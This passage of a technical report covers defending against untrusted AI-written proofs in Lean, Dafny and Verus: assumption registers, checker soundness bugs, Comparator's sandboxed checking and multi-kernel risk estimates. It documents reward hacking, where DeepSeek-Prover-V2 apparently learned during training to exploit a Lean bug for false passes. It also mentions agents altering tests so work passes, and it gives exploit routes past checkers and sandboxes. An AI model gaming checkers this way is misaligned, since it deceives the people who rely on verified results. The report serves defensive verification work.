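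Banning native evaluation rules out some useful automation, such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width numbers of the kind processors use. Proofs about code often need such facts. The Lean Language Reference describes tactics like this as generally trustworthy, since they add a fixed body of code that people have vetted. But it says these proofs can't be checked by external checkers, which have no access to Lean's compiler.

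When the author has been trained to pass the checker, banning native evaluation by default is safer. If a calculation is too slow for the kernel, the recipient can repeat it with a separately written program and then permit only the axiom for that calculation. The newer naming scheme makes this practical because approving one calculation no longer approves all the others.

### Assumptions that have to stay

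Industrial code relies on unverified hardware, operating systems and libraries, so its proofs need some assumptions. GCC's *Pragma Assume* says that the pragma is meant for facts about the external environment, which someone has to establish from outside the program. But an author can also use the pragma to hide a failed proof.

A workable rule is to require a named owner, a reason and a test for every assumption, and to bar the AI author from adding assumptions. The first two examples below come from AdaCore's documents and the third is invented. The owners and tests are suggestions.

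| Assumption | Owner | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock counter never reaches its maximum | Device engineer | The device doesn't stay on long enough | Check the condition while the program runs |
| For a limited range of angles, sine stays within a limited range | Numerical specialist | Its values at both ends, and the fact that it only rises or only falls between them | Compute it at many angles on the real hardware |
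| A network library never returns more data than the program requested | Engineer who maintains the connection | The library's documentation | Send many requests, including unusual sizes |

The owner's approval has to be stored somewhere the AI author has no write access. A SPARK annotation must include a reason, which in AdaCore's example is "reviewed by John Smith". GNATprove treats the reason as documentation and can't check whether Smith reviewed anything, so it would accept the same words from a coding agent.

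The test matters because the proof doesn't cover the code behind the assumption. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, from the documentation for HAMR, a set of tools for building embedded systems, points out that only testing executes the code that Verus assumes is correct. Tests can't establish that an assumption always holds, so the owner should choose the inputs most likely to break it. Some assumptions can also be kept as run-time checks, as in the clock example.

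The AI author should still be able to propose an assumption. Aiello's agent at first failed to introduce an axiom about sine, but after recording how Aiello had used one, it proposed a similar axiom that was correct. Under the rule, the agent would submit the axiom with an argument for it, and the build would keep rejecting the proof until the owner added the axiom to the permitted list.

Industry already has procedures close to this. NVIDIA's published process for SPARK includes a worksheet for reviewing justifications, which covers the condition and justification in each `pragma Assume`. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* links the verifier's own assumptions to steps in the process, such as peer review of Ada code outside SPARK.

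Those built-in assumptions are easy to overlook because nothing in the program marks them. For instance, GNATprove doesn't warn that a program might run out of memory, and it assumes that the compiler, operating system and hardware follow the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic. The `--assumptions` switch lists only some of the assumptions, covering the subprograms that verified code calls but not the code that calls verified code. The recipient has to copy the rest from AdaCore's manual into the same register and find an owner and a test for each one that applies.

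## Checker bugs that AI systems have found or used

A recipient who has frozen the specification and listed every assumption still relies on the checker. Since 2025, AI systems have helped expose flaws in several checkers, but only one case below involves a model trained on the checker's verdict. In the others, people used AI systems to search for or demonstrate flaws.

| Date | Who was searching | What got through | Where the flaw was |
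|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model rewarded for accepted proofs | Competition problems it hadn't proved | An old version of Lean, outside the kernel |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, told to look for bugs | Seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in Nanoda | Rocq and Nanoda |
| July 2026 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Potentially any theorem | Lean's kernel |
| July 2026 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture | Lean's kernel, plus an unrelated flaw in an old Nanoda |
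| September 2026 | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem | Native evaluation |

In proof assistants, "False" is a statement that can't be true, so anyone who proves it can prove anything else. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is an independent checker for Lean.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two language models that write proofs in Lean, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a pass-or-fail reward based on whether Lean accepted the proof. Each round of training used 8,192 attempts, 32 at each of 256 problems.

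The developers tested both models on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The larger model solved 49, and the smaller one solved 13 that the larger one missed, for a total of 62. The smaller model often used two facts about the sizes of sets that never appeared in the larger model's proofs, and the paper presented this as "skill discovery".

The scores themselves look odd. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the models solved this many:

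| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23 | 11 |
| 671 billion parameters | 16 | 49 |

On the paper's other four benchmarks, the larger model did better than the smaller one in both modes, and each model did better when it reasoned first. PutnamBench was the only benchmark where the smaller model, answering directly, beat both its own score with reasoning and the larger model's score without it.

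Wang Jingting found the problem within a day by looking at the proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion of the release that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's forum, Wang pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix relied on a command that searches the library for useful lemmas. People use this command in the middle of a proof, and if it finds nothing that completes the step, it prints suggestions and leaves the step unproved. Jason Rute noticed that a sample proof ignored most of the assumptions in the theorem it was meant to prove. Less than three hours after Wang's message, someone had run one of the proofs through another group's checking software, which marked it as incomplete.

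Forum members took another day or so to work out why Lean had reported no error. In versions up to 4.12.0, an unfinished step of this kind could sometimes suppress later warnings and errors, and Lean then discarded the theorem without reporting it. The facts about set sizes, which had looked like a clever technique, helped to trigger the bug. DeepSeek was using version 4.9.0, although later versions had already fixed the problem. Its software probably treated the absence of warnings and errors as a pass. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that prover's checking relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should be using the same mechanism.

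Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, asked the people who maintain Lean's main mathematical library whether their checks would have caught such a proof. Between them, the two discussions give these results:

| Check | Result on the false proof |
|---|---|
| Warnings in Lean's editor | None |
| Full build | Finishes without an error |
| lean4checker, which runs stored proofs through the kernel again | Passes, because Lean never stored the theorem |
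| Axiom report | Fails, because Lean doesn't recognize the theorem's name |
| Comparison with the required statement | Fails, because the theorem is missing |
| Mathlib's automatic checks | Would fail, because they reject commands that print suggestions |

A recipient's script therefore has to treat a missing theorem as a failure. While investigating, Thomas Zhu found a different bug in version 4.19.0 that could make the axiom report list no axioms for an unfinished proof. Lean still printed an error in that case. A script that required both an error-free build and an acceptable axiom report would have caught both bugs.

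### What happened to the scores

The bug didn't affect the larger model's result on PutnamBench. George Tsoukalas, who handles submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard, rechecked all 49 proofs with SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with the required statement, and all of them passed. But he also found that two of the formal statements contained errors that made the problems much easier than intended. Correcting these specification errors lowered the official score from 49 to 47 out of 657.

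The bug affected the 13 extra problems. By August 2025 DeepSeek had revised the paper to acknowledge that the smaller model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The bug also appeared in one of DeepSeek's 439 published proofs for miniF2F, a set of mostly high-school problems. The revised release omitted that proof, and the larger model's score in the matching category dropped from 18 to 17. GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, concluded that the larger model had probably produced the proof, but the revised paper says the pattern does not appear in that model's output.

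The revised paper also describes the model exploiting contradictory assumptions in a problem from another benchmark, which no improvement to Lean would have prevented.

### Did training teach the model to use the bug?

This is an inference, because DeepSeek hasn't published its training logs, but the evidence is good. Xin said he had not seen the search command in any proof by the previous model, which used the same testing environment. If the new model used the command in one attempt out of 10,000 (an invented figure), the command would appear in more than half of the training rounds. Any attempt in which it produced a false pass would earn the full reward. The smaller model could also have learned to use the command from the larger one, because DeepSeek trained it on output from the larger model's reinforcement learning before putting it through reinforcement learning too.

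Rute objected that if the command could complete any proof, he would have expected the model to use it much more often. Leni Aniva, another participant, suggested that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model long enough for its use to become common. That fits the earlier exponential-weights example, in which an exploit stays rare for many updates before it spreads. The bug also appeared only in certain circumstances, so using the command would often have brought no reward.

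Participants also disagreed about what to call the bug. Patrick Massot argued that "soundness bug" means a bug in the kernel, which had never accepted these proofs, and that the main fault was DeepSeek's failure to check whether the kernel had accepted them. Rute dropped the term. Massot's distinction helps in deciding what to repair, but training rewarded the model for getting past the whole checking process, and the weakest part of that process was the program that reported the verdict.

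### Models told to look for bugs

In March 2026 a search using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and two in Nanoda, but none in Lean's official kernel. The model's task was to find flaws, so the results don't show that a model trained to prove theorems would find the same ones.

The counts can't be used to rank the three checkers because they depend on how much effort went into each search, how many features each checker has, and whether two proofs with the same cause count once or twice. They also cast little doubt on existing work in Rocq, such as the verified C compiler, because its developers had no reason to look for such flaws.

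The failure to find a bug in Lean's kernel is even weaker evidence of how many bugs it had. On July 22, less than five months later, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in the kernel. The release notes (Lean, 2026) credit Patrick Hulin, who found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel should reject a definition that contains a loose variable, meaning one that nothing in the definition introduces. It rejected them in ordinary definitions and theorems, but not in opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from other proofs.

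An author could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. The developers therefore concluded that the bug created no new kind of attack. The bug didn't affect people who used Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for proofs from possibly dishonest authors.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

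The next bug did affect Comparator. The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve the number when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture for nearly a century.

Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a complete Lean proof that the conjecture is false. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes at length from de Moura's account of what happened.

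| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 21 | Nanoda's developers fix a bug that Jeremy Chen had reported |
| July 25 | Kumar publishes the "disproof", which he produced with AI assistance |
| July 28 | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of False and reports the bug to Lean's developers |
| One hour later | The developers post a fix, which Joachim Breitner reviews |
| July 28 | Lean 4.32.2 comes out with the fix |
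| August 10 | Lean 4.33.0 adds further kernel fixes |

The bug was a missing check in how the kernel handled certain data types. A tree, for example, can consist of a value and a list of smaller trees, so its definition mentions "tree" inside "list". Lean calls this a nested inductive type, and the kernel replaces the nested part with an auxiliary type. Some types also have a phantom parameter, which their contents never use. The replacement left this parameter out, so the kernel never checked it. An invalid value there could lead the kernel to accept a proof of False. The fix makes the kernel check the parameter.

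De Moura describes this as an error in the program rather than a gap in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit it, because the front end, which processes code before it reaches the kernel, catches the invalid value. The author had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check that parameter, but a week-old copy accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug. The old version failed to check a type's name when a proof extracted one field from a structured value. The "disproof" got past both checkers because the part that Lean's kernel never examined contained an expression that the old Nanoda would wrongly accept. In a June talk, Lean (2026) had recommended independent kernels because their disagreements expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Here both kernels accepted the proof, although a copy of Nanoda with the July fix would have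 rejected it.

An honest author would be extremely unlikely to trigger both bugs in the same place. The odds for someone trying to get past both checkers depend on how many bugs are available and who knows about them. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the Nanoda bug had become public just before, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that both bugs came to light at the same time because models had become good enough to find them. If the model did use the report, publishing a fix gave it a way past every copy of Nanoda that hadn't been updated.

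What the case shows about AI systems also depends on what Kumar asked for. "AI assistance" could mean that he told a model to break Lean, in which case it would have done what he wanted, or that he told it to settle the Collatz conjecture, in which case it would have gamed the checker. In both cases, a person published the result and the developers could repair the bug within days.

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the false disproof, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

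### Further fixes in August

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from Lean (2026), list twelve kernel changes under soundness and robustness. Five fix soundness bugs and another fixes a possible one. The rest mostly add checks as a precaution. Hulin's bug and Kumar's are two of the five, which leaves three others:

- One was in the module system, which controls what files can see of one another.
- One involved names that clashed with those the kernel uses internally for nested types.
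- One occurred because the kernel failed to recognize that certain types might turn out to be propositions, which have special rules.

The bug involving propositions could also get a false proof past Comparator, as Kumar's could, unless the recipient used an external checker such as Nanoda as well. The list does not record who found these three bugs or whether an AI system was involved.

These fixes came out less than two weeks after Gopinathan's report. That could mean the kernel still contains many bugs, or that its developers have now found most of those close to the first ones. The July cases show that Lean's kernel was not yet the nearly bug-free core that Rute predicted, but the new checks bring it closer. In the notes for version 4.32.2, the developers promise more hardening, testing and independent checkers (Lean, 2026).

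Users benefit from a fix only after they upgrade, and upgrading can break existing proofs. RexWang, a participant in the Jiang thread, tried DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19.0, and 73 failed, mostly for harmless reasons such as renamed lemmas. A lab with a large collection of proofs therefore has a reason to stay with an old version, as DeepSeek did, even though that version still has bugs the developers have since fixed. The lab can avoid some of the work of repairing proofs by upgrading the separate checker used for the final check, as long as that checker can still read the old proofs.

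### Whether training found any of the kernel bugs

De Moura has said that AI systems in training sometimes try to cheat in this way, and he is well placed to know because AI companies use Lean to train their models. His statement supports treating an unreviewed proof as potentially hostile. But it isn't evidence that a model in training has found an unknown kernel bug, since an attempt to cheat can be as simple as adding a false axiom, which an axiom report would catch.

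The strongest evidence that training led a model to exploit a bug comes from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and that bug was outside the kernel. It is still unknown whether any of the reported kernel bugs were first found during training. The people credited with the July bugs used AI systems to find or exploit them, but a lab's model could have come across the same flaw earlier without their knowledge. A false pass in training might be one accepted proof among millions, and nobody would have a reason to read it unless a stricter checker rejected it.

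The July bugs were probably harder to find in training than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's models needed only ordinary proof commands, which they could combine by chance. Kumar's and Hulin's bugs required a program that interfered with the kernel, and a model that writes only short proofs is unlikely to produce one. A coding agent that can write whole files might produce one more often, particularly if it has read the kernel's source code or bug reports.

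Participants in the Jiang thread discussed a similar possibility in 2025. Lean code can run operating system commands, so a model could in principle replace the program that checks its work. Zhu considered this very unlikely because such attacks don't appear in the training data. Alex Meiburg replied that the underlying language model must have seen Lean code that calls the operating system, and that AI agents had already altered tests to make their work pass. Zhu accepted the criticism, though Meiburg saw no need to worry until a prover had made such a call at least once.

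### Bugs in solver-based verifiers

Dafny and Verus have more code that can go wrong, because they depend on a solver and a translator. The counts given earlier, four soundness bugs in Z3 and cvc5 and three translation bugs in one version of Verus, cover only parts of these systems and are not estimates of how many bugs remain. Lean's list of five bugs also doesn't show that its kernel is less reliable than a solver, because the totals depend on how hard people look for bugs and how openly developers report them.

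For a solver, "soundness bug" can mean two kinds of mistake with very different consequences for a verifier:

| Correct answer | Solver's answer | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Rejects code that meets its specification |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Accepts code that violates its specification |

Z3's *[nseq] Soundness bug* (2026), a report that a coding agent drafted in March, describes a bug of the harmless kind. A new solver for text strings, still under development, answered "satisfiable" for formulas that were unsatisfiable. This would waste an honest programmer's time, but a model in training would get no reward from it. Counting both kinds together overstates how many bugs a model could learn to exploit from verifier reward.

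TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a more serious case. The company was testing its own verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. It found a misplaced overflow check in the part of cvc5 that handles arithmetic in finite fields, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit. TBTL says the error, which it has since fixed, could invalidate the verification of such programs. It does not link the bug to a model in training.

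That bug would not affect a typical Dafny program, because Dafny sends its formulas to Z3 and the program doesn't need finite-field arithmetic. A bug in a rarely used part of a solver is relatively safe if the author isn't trying to reach it. But whoever writes Dafny or Verus code chooses the data types, operations and assertions that the tool turns into formulas, and so has some control over which parts of the solver run. A model trained on the checker's verdict could learn an unusual way of writing code because the solver wrongly returns "unsatisfiable" for it, even if nothing in training shows why it works.

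In some ways, a bug in the translator or solver used by Dafny or Verus would be easier to exploit than the July bugs in Lean. Kumar's proof had to bypass Lean's front end to reach the faulty code, whereas Dafny and Verus send ordinary assertions to the translator and solver. Models are already being trained on verdicts of this kind, as in Tan's experiments with Dafny, and an attempt that exploited a solver bug could get past his safeguards.

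The false pass would also be harder to detect afterwards. When Lean's developers fix the kernel, a recipient can recheck a stored proof with the new version. Dafny and Verus normally store no such proof, so the recipient has to run the whole verification again, and a correct program may fail because the new solver searches differently. If a program fails, the recipient has to find out whether the new solver needs another hint or the old one accepted something false.

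## Checking the proof out of the author's reach

Computer scientists worked out how to accept code from a stranger long before AI systems wrote any. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula considered an operating system that has to run a small program from an unknown source inside its own core, such as a filter that selects network packets. The exchange goes like this:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, for example rules about which memory a program may read or write.
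2. The producer sends machine code, along with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer's software works out from the code and the policy which formula has to be true.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly that formula.
5. The consumer runs the code.

Steps 3 and 4 happen on the consumer's machine, with software that the producer can't touch. If someone alters the code on the way, the consumer derives a different formula and the old proof normally fails. If the altered code passes, it still obeys the policy. The consumer therefore doesn't have to know who the producer is or trust them.

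Proof assistants were developed among colleagues, and their everyday use differs from Necula's arrangement. A Lean user normally builds and checks a proof in the same program, and the author's file can run its own code while that program is running. To return to Necula's arrangement, the recipient has to separate checking the proof from building it.

### Lean's four levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference sets out four levels of checking, each stricter than the one before.

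| Level | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches gaps in this proof and honest bugs in the programs that helped write it | The authors of imported files finished their proofs and declared no bad axioms |
| Axiom report | Catches unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere beneath the theorem | Those authors were honest |
| Recheck of stored proofs with lean4checker | Catches theorems that entered Lean's records without a proper check | The stored files are well formed, and no code has tampered with the machine or the meaning of the statement |
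| Comparator | Catches actively malicious proofs, and bugs that affect some of the checkers but not all | The challenge file is right and the sandbox holds |

The manual's advice on when to use Comparator is a little inconsistent. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, yet it suggests that only high-risk cases need Comparator, and gives "unaligned AI" as one of them. Someone who receives a proof from a model usually can't tell whether that model is aligned, so the cautious choice is to use Comparator every time.

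*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example that gets past the other three levels. An author redefines the plus sign for whole numbers to mean multiplication, then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The file builds, the stored proof passes a recheck and the axiom report is clean. Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is correct to accept the proof, because the theorem now means 1 × 0 = 0. The only way to catch this is to compare the theorem with a statement that the author played no part in writing.

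Rob Lewis had already written a tool for that comparison, an autograder for students' work, and GasStationManager had written another, SafeVerify. Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, describes SafeVerify as taking two compiled files. One contains the required theorems and definitions with blanks, and the other should fill them in. SafeVerify replays the second file's proofs through the kernel and checks that they use only the three standard axioms. Rute wanted Lean's developers to maintain an official tool of this kind and to treat any failure in it as seriously as a kernel bug.

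Like lean4checker, SafeVerify reads Lean's compiled files. Lean loads these files straight into memory without validating their format, so an author could use a malformed file to attack the checker.

### How Comparator works

Lean's developers built Comparator to judge AI systems in a series of mathematics competitions. The recipient supplies a challenge file and a short configuration that names the theorems to check and the axioms to permit. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program then does the following:

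1. It builds the challenge file in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can write to almost nothing on the machine.
2. It exports the result as inert data, a list of definitions, statements and proofs with nothing in it that can run.
3. It builds and exports the author's file in the same way.
4. It compares the required theorems in the two exports, along with every definition that their statements use.
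5. It confirms that the author's proofs use only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the author's export through Lean's kernel and, if the recipient has asked for it, through Nanoda.

Step 4 catches Rute's plus sign because its definition differs from the one in the challenge file. It would also have caught DeepSeek's missing theorems. The author's code can run only during the build in step 3, since the later steps only process data.

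The recipient loses all this protection if they have already compiled the author's file some other way, since that file could have rewritten the challenge. Even opening a Lean file in an editor can run its code, as Rute points out, so the recipient shouldn't open a submission in one before running Comparator. The sandbox lets the author's code read the whole disk, so that machine is a poor place to keep hidden tests. Nanoda is off in the sample configuration, so the recipient has to install it and turn it on.

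Isolation takes time, and some services skip it. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* compares a proof with a required statement but relies on the Lean environment behaving correctly. Axiom Math acknowledges in its documentation that "a sufficiently creative adversary" can make an invalid proof look valid, and recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code. A fast check like this is useful for discarding failures, provided everything it accepts then goes through Comparator.

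Reservoir's *lean eval* describes a benchmark built around Comparator. The model writes in its own submission files, while the statement, the configuration and a file that connects the two belong to the benchmark. Comparator and Nanoda then check the result. If a lab rewarded a model for passing such a benchmark, the lab would need another checker not used in training.

### What Comparator leaves to trust

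Anyone who relies on Comparator still assumes that Lean's logic is consistent, that Comparator works, that the sandbox is secure, that no bug affects every checker, and that the challenge file means what the recipient intended. Adding checkers helps only with bugs in the checkers, because they all receive the same data from the same exporter after the same sandboxed build.

The sandbox Comparator uses, landrun, has a vulnerability. The recommended command includes a workaround, and according to Reservoir, a fix is expected in Linux 7.1. A recipient who leaves out the workaround gets a weaker sandbox with no visible sign that it is weaker. A more cautious recipient can build the author's file on a separate machine that holds nothing of value and copy only the results off it.

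Proofs about software bring another difficulty, because the buyer of a sorting routine wants to run it, whereas a mathematician needs only to know that a proof exists. The challenge file therefore has to leave the definition of `sort` blank for the author to fill in. Comparator confirms that the author's `sort` has the right name and type, uses no forbidden axiom and satisfies the theorem, but its developers warn that authors can game many challenges of this kind. For instance, an author asked whether a famous conjecture is true or false can give the conjecture itself as the answer and prove in one step that the two are equivalent. The developers say that a further verifier, possibly a person, must always inspect what went into the blank, which for machine-written code means inspecting every submission.

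An author could define the output of `sort` as "some ordered list with the same elements as the input". Such a list always exists, so the definition meets both clauses using only the standard axioms, but it gives the computer no way to find the list. Lean normally won't compile such a definition. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss described how an author could get around this restriction with a program that compiles, satisfies its theorem and never finishes.

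Voss also pointed out that an author can give a definition a replacement that the compiler uses instead, and that Lean doesn't track such replacements as it tracks axioms. Comparator could therefore accept a correct `sort` while the recipient runs something else. GasStationManager banned the relevant keywords in submitted files and called the ban a hack, but it is still worth having. The recipient should also run the compiled program in a sandbox with a time limit, on inputs the author hasn't seen, and compare its answers with the proved definition's.

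### Whether several checkers must all fail at once

If Comparator uses both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, a false proof has to get past both. This is excellent protection against accidents, because an honest mistake would have to coincide with a weakness in every checker. Suppose that each checker wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 1,000, a made-up figure, and that the checkers' errors are independent. Then two checkers would both accept a given flawed proof one time in a million, and three would all accept it one time in a billion.

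An author selected for passing doesn't need that coincidence. If it can put several flaws to use in one proof, each checker only has to have some open flaw, meaning one that the author can find and that the recipient's copy still contains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such flaws turn up at random in each checker, *r* times a year, and that each stays open for a time *T*. For *k* independent checkers:

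```
chance that every checker has an open flaw  =  (1 − e^(−r × T))^k
```

With two flaws a year per checker, the results depend heavily on how quickly the recipient installs fixes:

| Checkers | Accident: all accept a given flawed proof | Selected author, flaws open for five weeks | Selected author, flaws open for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 17.5% | 86% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 75% |
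| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.5% | 65% |

The percentages are also worse than they look beside the other column, because they give the share of days on which the author could get any claim accepted, as often as it liked. Adding another checker still reduces the risk, but by a factor of about six instead of a thousand, and by very little if the recipient upgrades once a year. Keeping two checkers up to date is far safer here than using three old ones.

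The calculation favors the author by assuming that any two flaws can be combined in one proof. A checker that lacks a particular flaw will normally reject the proof at the point where the author exploits it, so the author has to get something else past that checker in the same place. This was possible in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because Lean's kernel never examined that part of the proof. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, release notes in the Lean Language Reference, attributes the combination to the nature of that particular bug. Other flaws may not leave any part of the proof unexamined. If only one pair in four could be combined, the 3.1% in the table would fall to about 0.8%.

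The calculation understates the recipient's risk in another way, because checkers can share a flaw. The table below lists the flaws that could affect Comparator users, or that arose in the software beneath Lean's kernel, according to the July notes and two later sets in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* and *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*.

| Flaw | Fix | Would Nanoda have caught it? |
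|---|---|---|
| An unchecked part of some data types (the Collatz case) | July 28 | Yes, but the author could combine it with a separate flaw in an old Nanoda |
| Failure to recognize that some types might be propositions | August 10 | Yes |
| Treating an unresolved case as "not a proposition" | August 21 | No, it accepted the false proof too |
| Saved comparisons that changed the answers to later ones | August 21 | Yes |
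| A counter that could overflow and corrupt memory | August 21 | Yes, because it doesn't run on Lean's runtime |
| Errors in old versions of an arithmetic library | August 21 | Yes, if it didn't use that library |

Nanoda is clearly worth using, since it had only one of these flaws. But in less than a month, false proofs got past both checkers in two ways, once through a combination of flaws and once through a flaw they shared. Lean's developers believe that a third checker, Lean4Lean, did not have the shared flaw.

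Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the August problem with saved comparisons. An OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits for it, and Nanoda caught both. OpenAI's models also generated an exploit for the August flaw that Nanoda shared. It's unclear from the release notes whether anyone had told the models to look for bugs or whether some of these finds began as cheating during training.

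### A larger field of checkers

Lean hosts a public comparison of proof checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena. The round under way in late November 2026 tested 36 entries on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen entries, including Lean's kernel, Nanoda and Lean4Lean, rejected all 97. Six entries, written in five programming languages between them, accepted the same invalid proof. Some of the six are obviously related, so these are fewer than six separate mistakes, but writing a checker in a new language isn't enough to make it independent.

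A perfect score is only modest evidence that a checker is sound. Anyone can download the test proofs and adjust a checker until it rejects them, and the suite can't test for flaws nobody has found. A perfect score does show that a checker no longer has a known flaw, which helps a recipient decide whether to upgrade.

Requiring every checker to accept can also block valid proofs. Lean4Lean wrongly rejected seven valid tests in the same round, and the suite contains 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. So a disagreement between checkers doesn't prove that the author cheated, but the recipient should hold the code back until someone has explained it.

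Speed has become less of an obstacle. In the 2025 discussion, Chris Bailey, who wrote Nanoda, objected that replaying a whole project was unsuitable for an AI training loop. By the arena's estimates of processor time, checking all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, takes Lean's kernel about 34 minutes, Nanoda 16 minutes and the fastest checker about one minute. The Cedar test takes Lean's kernel two and a half minutes and the fastest checker about ten seconds. These figures exclude the time a training loop would also need to build and export a proof.

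The exported data is worth keeping after the check. It can't run anything, so the recipient can safely recheck it with each new version of each checker. A proof that relied on a flaw in a checker will then fail once the developers fix that flaw, even if nobody suspected the proof when it arrived. The code may already be in use by then, which is a reason to wait a few weeks before relying on a proof for anything critical.

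### Many kernels, small kernels and verified kernels

De Moura and his colleagues favor many independent kernels. Lean's June slides listed four, written in C++, Rust and Lean, with an open invitation to build another. The argument that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs holds even when an author can combine flaws. Developers can run every kernel on every new proof and investigate any disagreement. Much of the benefit may come from fixing flaws this way before an author finds them.

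Paulson responded to the false Collatz disproof on his blog, Machine Logic, by asking why everything is in the kernel. Lean's kernel itself processes definitions of types such as trees, and the Collatz flaw was in the code that does so. In Isabelle's usual logic, a program outside the kernel constructs such types from simpler notions, and the kernel checks each step. If that program has a bug, the construction fails and no false theorem results. Even so, Paulson allows that a "monstrous bug" might turn up tomorrow.

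The two approaches are somewhat at odds. Isabelle normally discards the steps of a proof, so outsiders have less to check with a second kernel, while Lean keeps them but its kernel has to do more. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, has written a checker that draws on both approaches. It translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler ones and checks the translation. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits and rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the arena. Lean's developers have also begun to narrow what the kernel accepts. Since August, the kernel has by default refused whole numbers larger than 128 megabytes, which very few legitimate proofs need.

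Another answer is to prove the checker correct. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to do this with Lean4Lean, a checker they wrote in Lean so that they could prove in Lean that it follows the rules of the logic. The work is unfinished, and nested data types, where the Collatz flaw arose, are among the last pieces without a formal treatment. Candle is further along. It implements the logic of HOL Light, the proof assistant behind some of AWS's cryptographic proofs. Its developers, including Ramana Kumar, who published the false Collatz disproof, have proved it sound down to the machine code that runs.

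By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency, so Lean4Lean can at best show that the program follows Lean's rules. Someone has to argue separately that the rules are sound. The proof about the checker also needs a checker. This circularity is less of a problem when people wrote the proof in good faith, because honest mistakes rarely coincide with a soundness bug. That reassurance doesn't apply if a model trained on the checker's verdict wrote the proof. AI agents produced Philipp's certificate checkers, for instance, so their proofs need the same scrutiny as any other machine-written proof.

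Candle's approach looks strongest against an author that combines flaws, because its proof rules out a whole class of them. But it helps only with proofs in HOL Light's logic. Until Lean4Lean is finished, a recipient of Lean code can only run several kernels and upgrade them promptly.

### The wager

Two specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether experts can make up for what Comparator misses. Max wins if, within a year of their 2026 announcement, all of the following happen:

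- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine it and discuss it on the Lean community's forum.
- The proof is wrong, because of either a subtly misleading statement or a flaw in Lean.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover this.

Max, who has a background in formal methods and computer security, argues that companies are under great pressure to train models on proof checking and that such training keeps producing models that cheat. He thinks this may have exposed some of the soundness bugs OpenAI reported. He also expects models to get better at hiding what they do, and he has learned from working in security not to assume that anyone has found every hole.

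Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for a living, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs, and he expects models to use them. But he is betting that the exploits will be caught, because an exploit has to survive every kind of inspection and most are brittle. The malformed definition in the Collatz proof, for example, fails as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source code. Investigators can run tests like that on every definition in a proof, and they can do so safely because the export is inert. He does worry that a model can bury a small exploit in millions of lines, and he admits that he has given less thought to misleading statements.

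Thomas's argument seems stronger for a proof of a famous conjecture, because such a proof attracts skilled people who already doubt it. The Collatz proof would not have won Max the bet, because reviewers could see that it relied on a cheat. But the terms also let him win through a bad specification, which may be his best chance because no kernel can detect one.

For someone accepting ordinary code, the outcome will mean less than it seems, because nobody assembles two Lean experts to study a routine that sorts customer records. If Thomas wins, that will suggest experts can find an exploit when they are looking for one. The recipient can still automate the tests Thomas describes and run them on every submission, but an author trained against those tests would learn to pass them too.

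### What solver-based verifiers can offer instead

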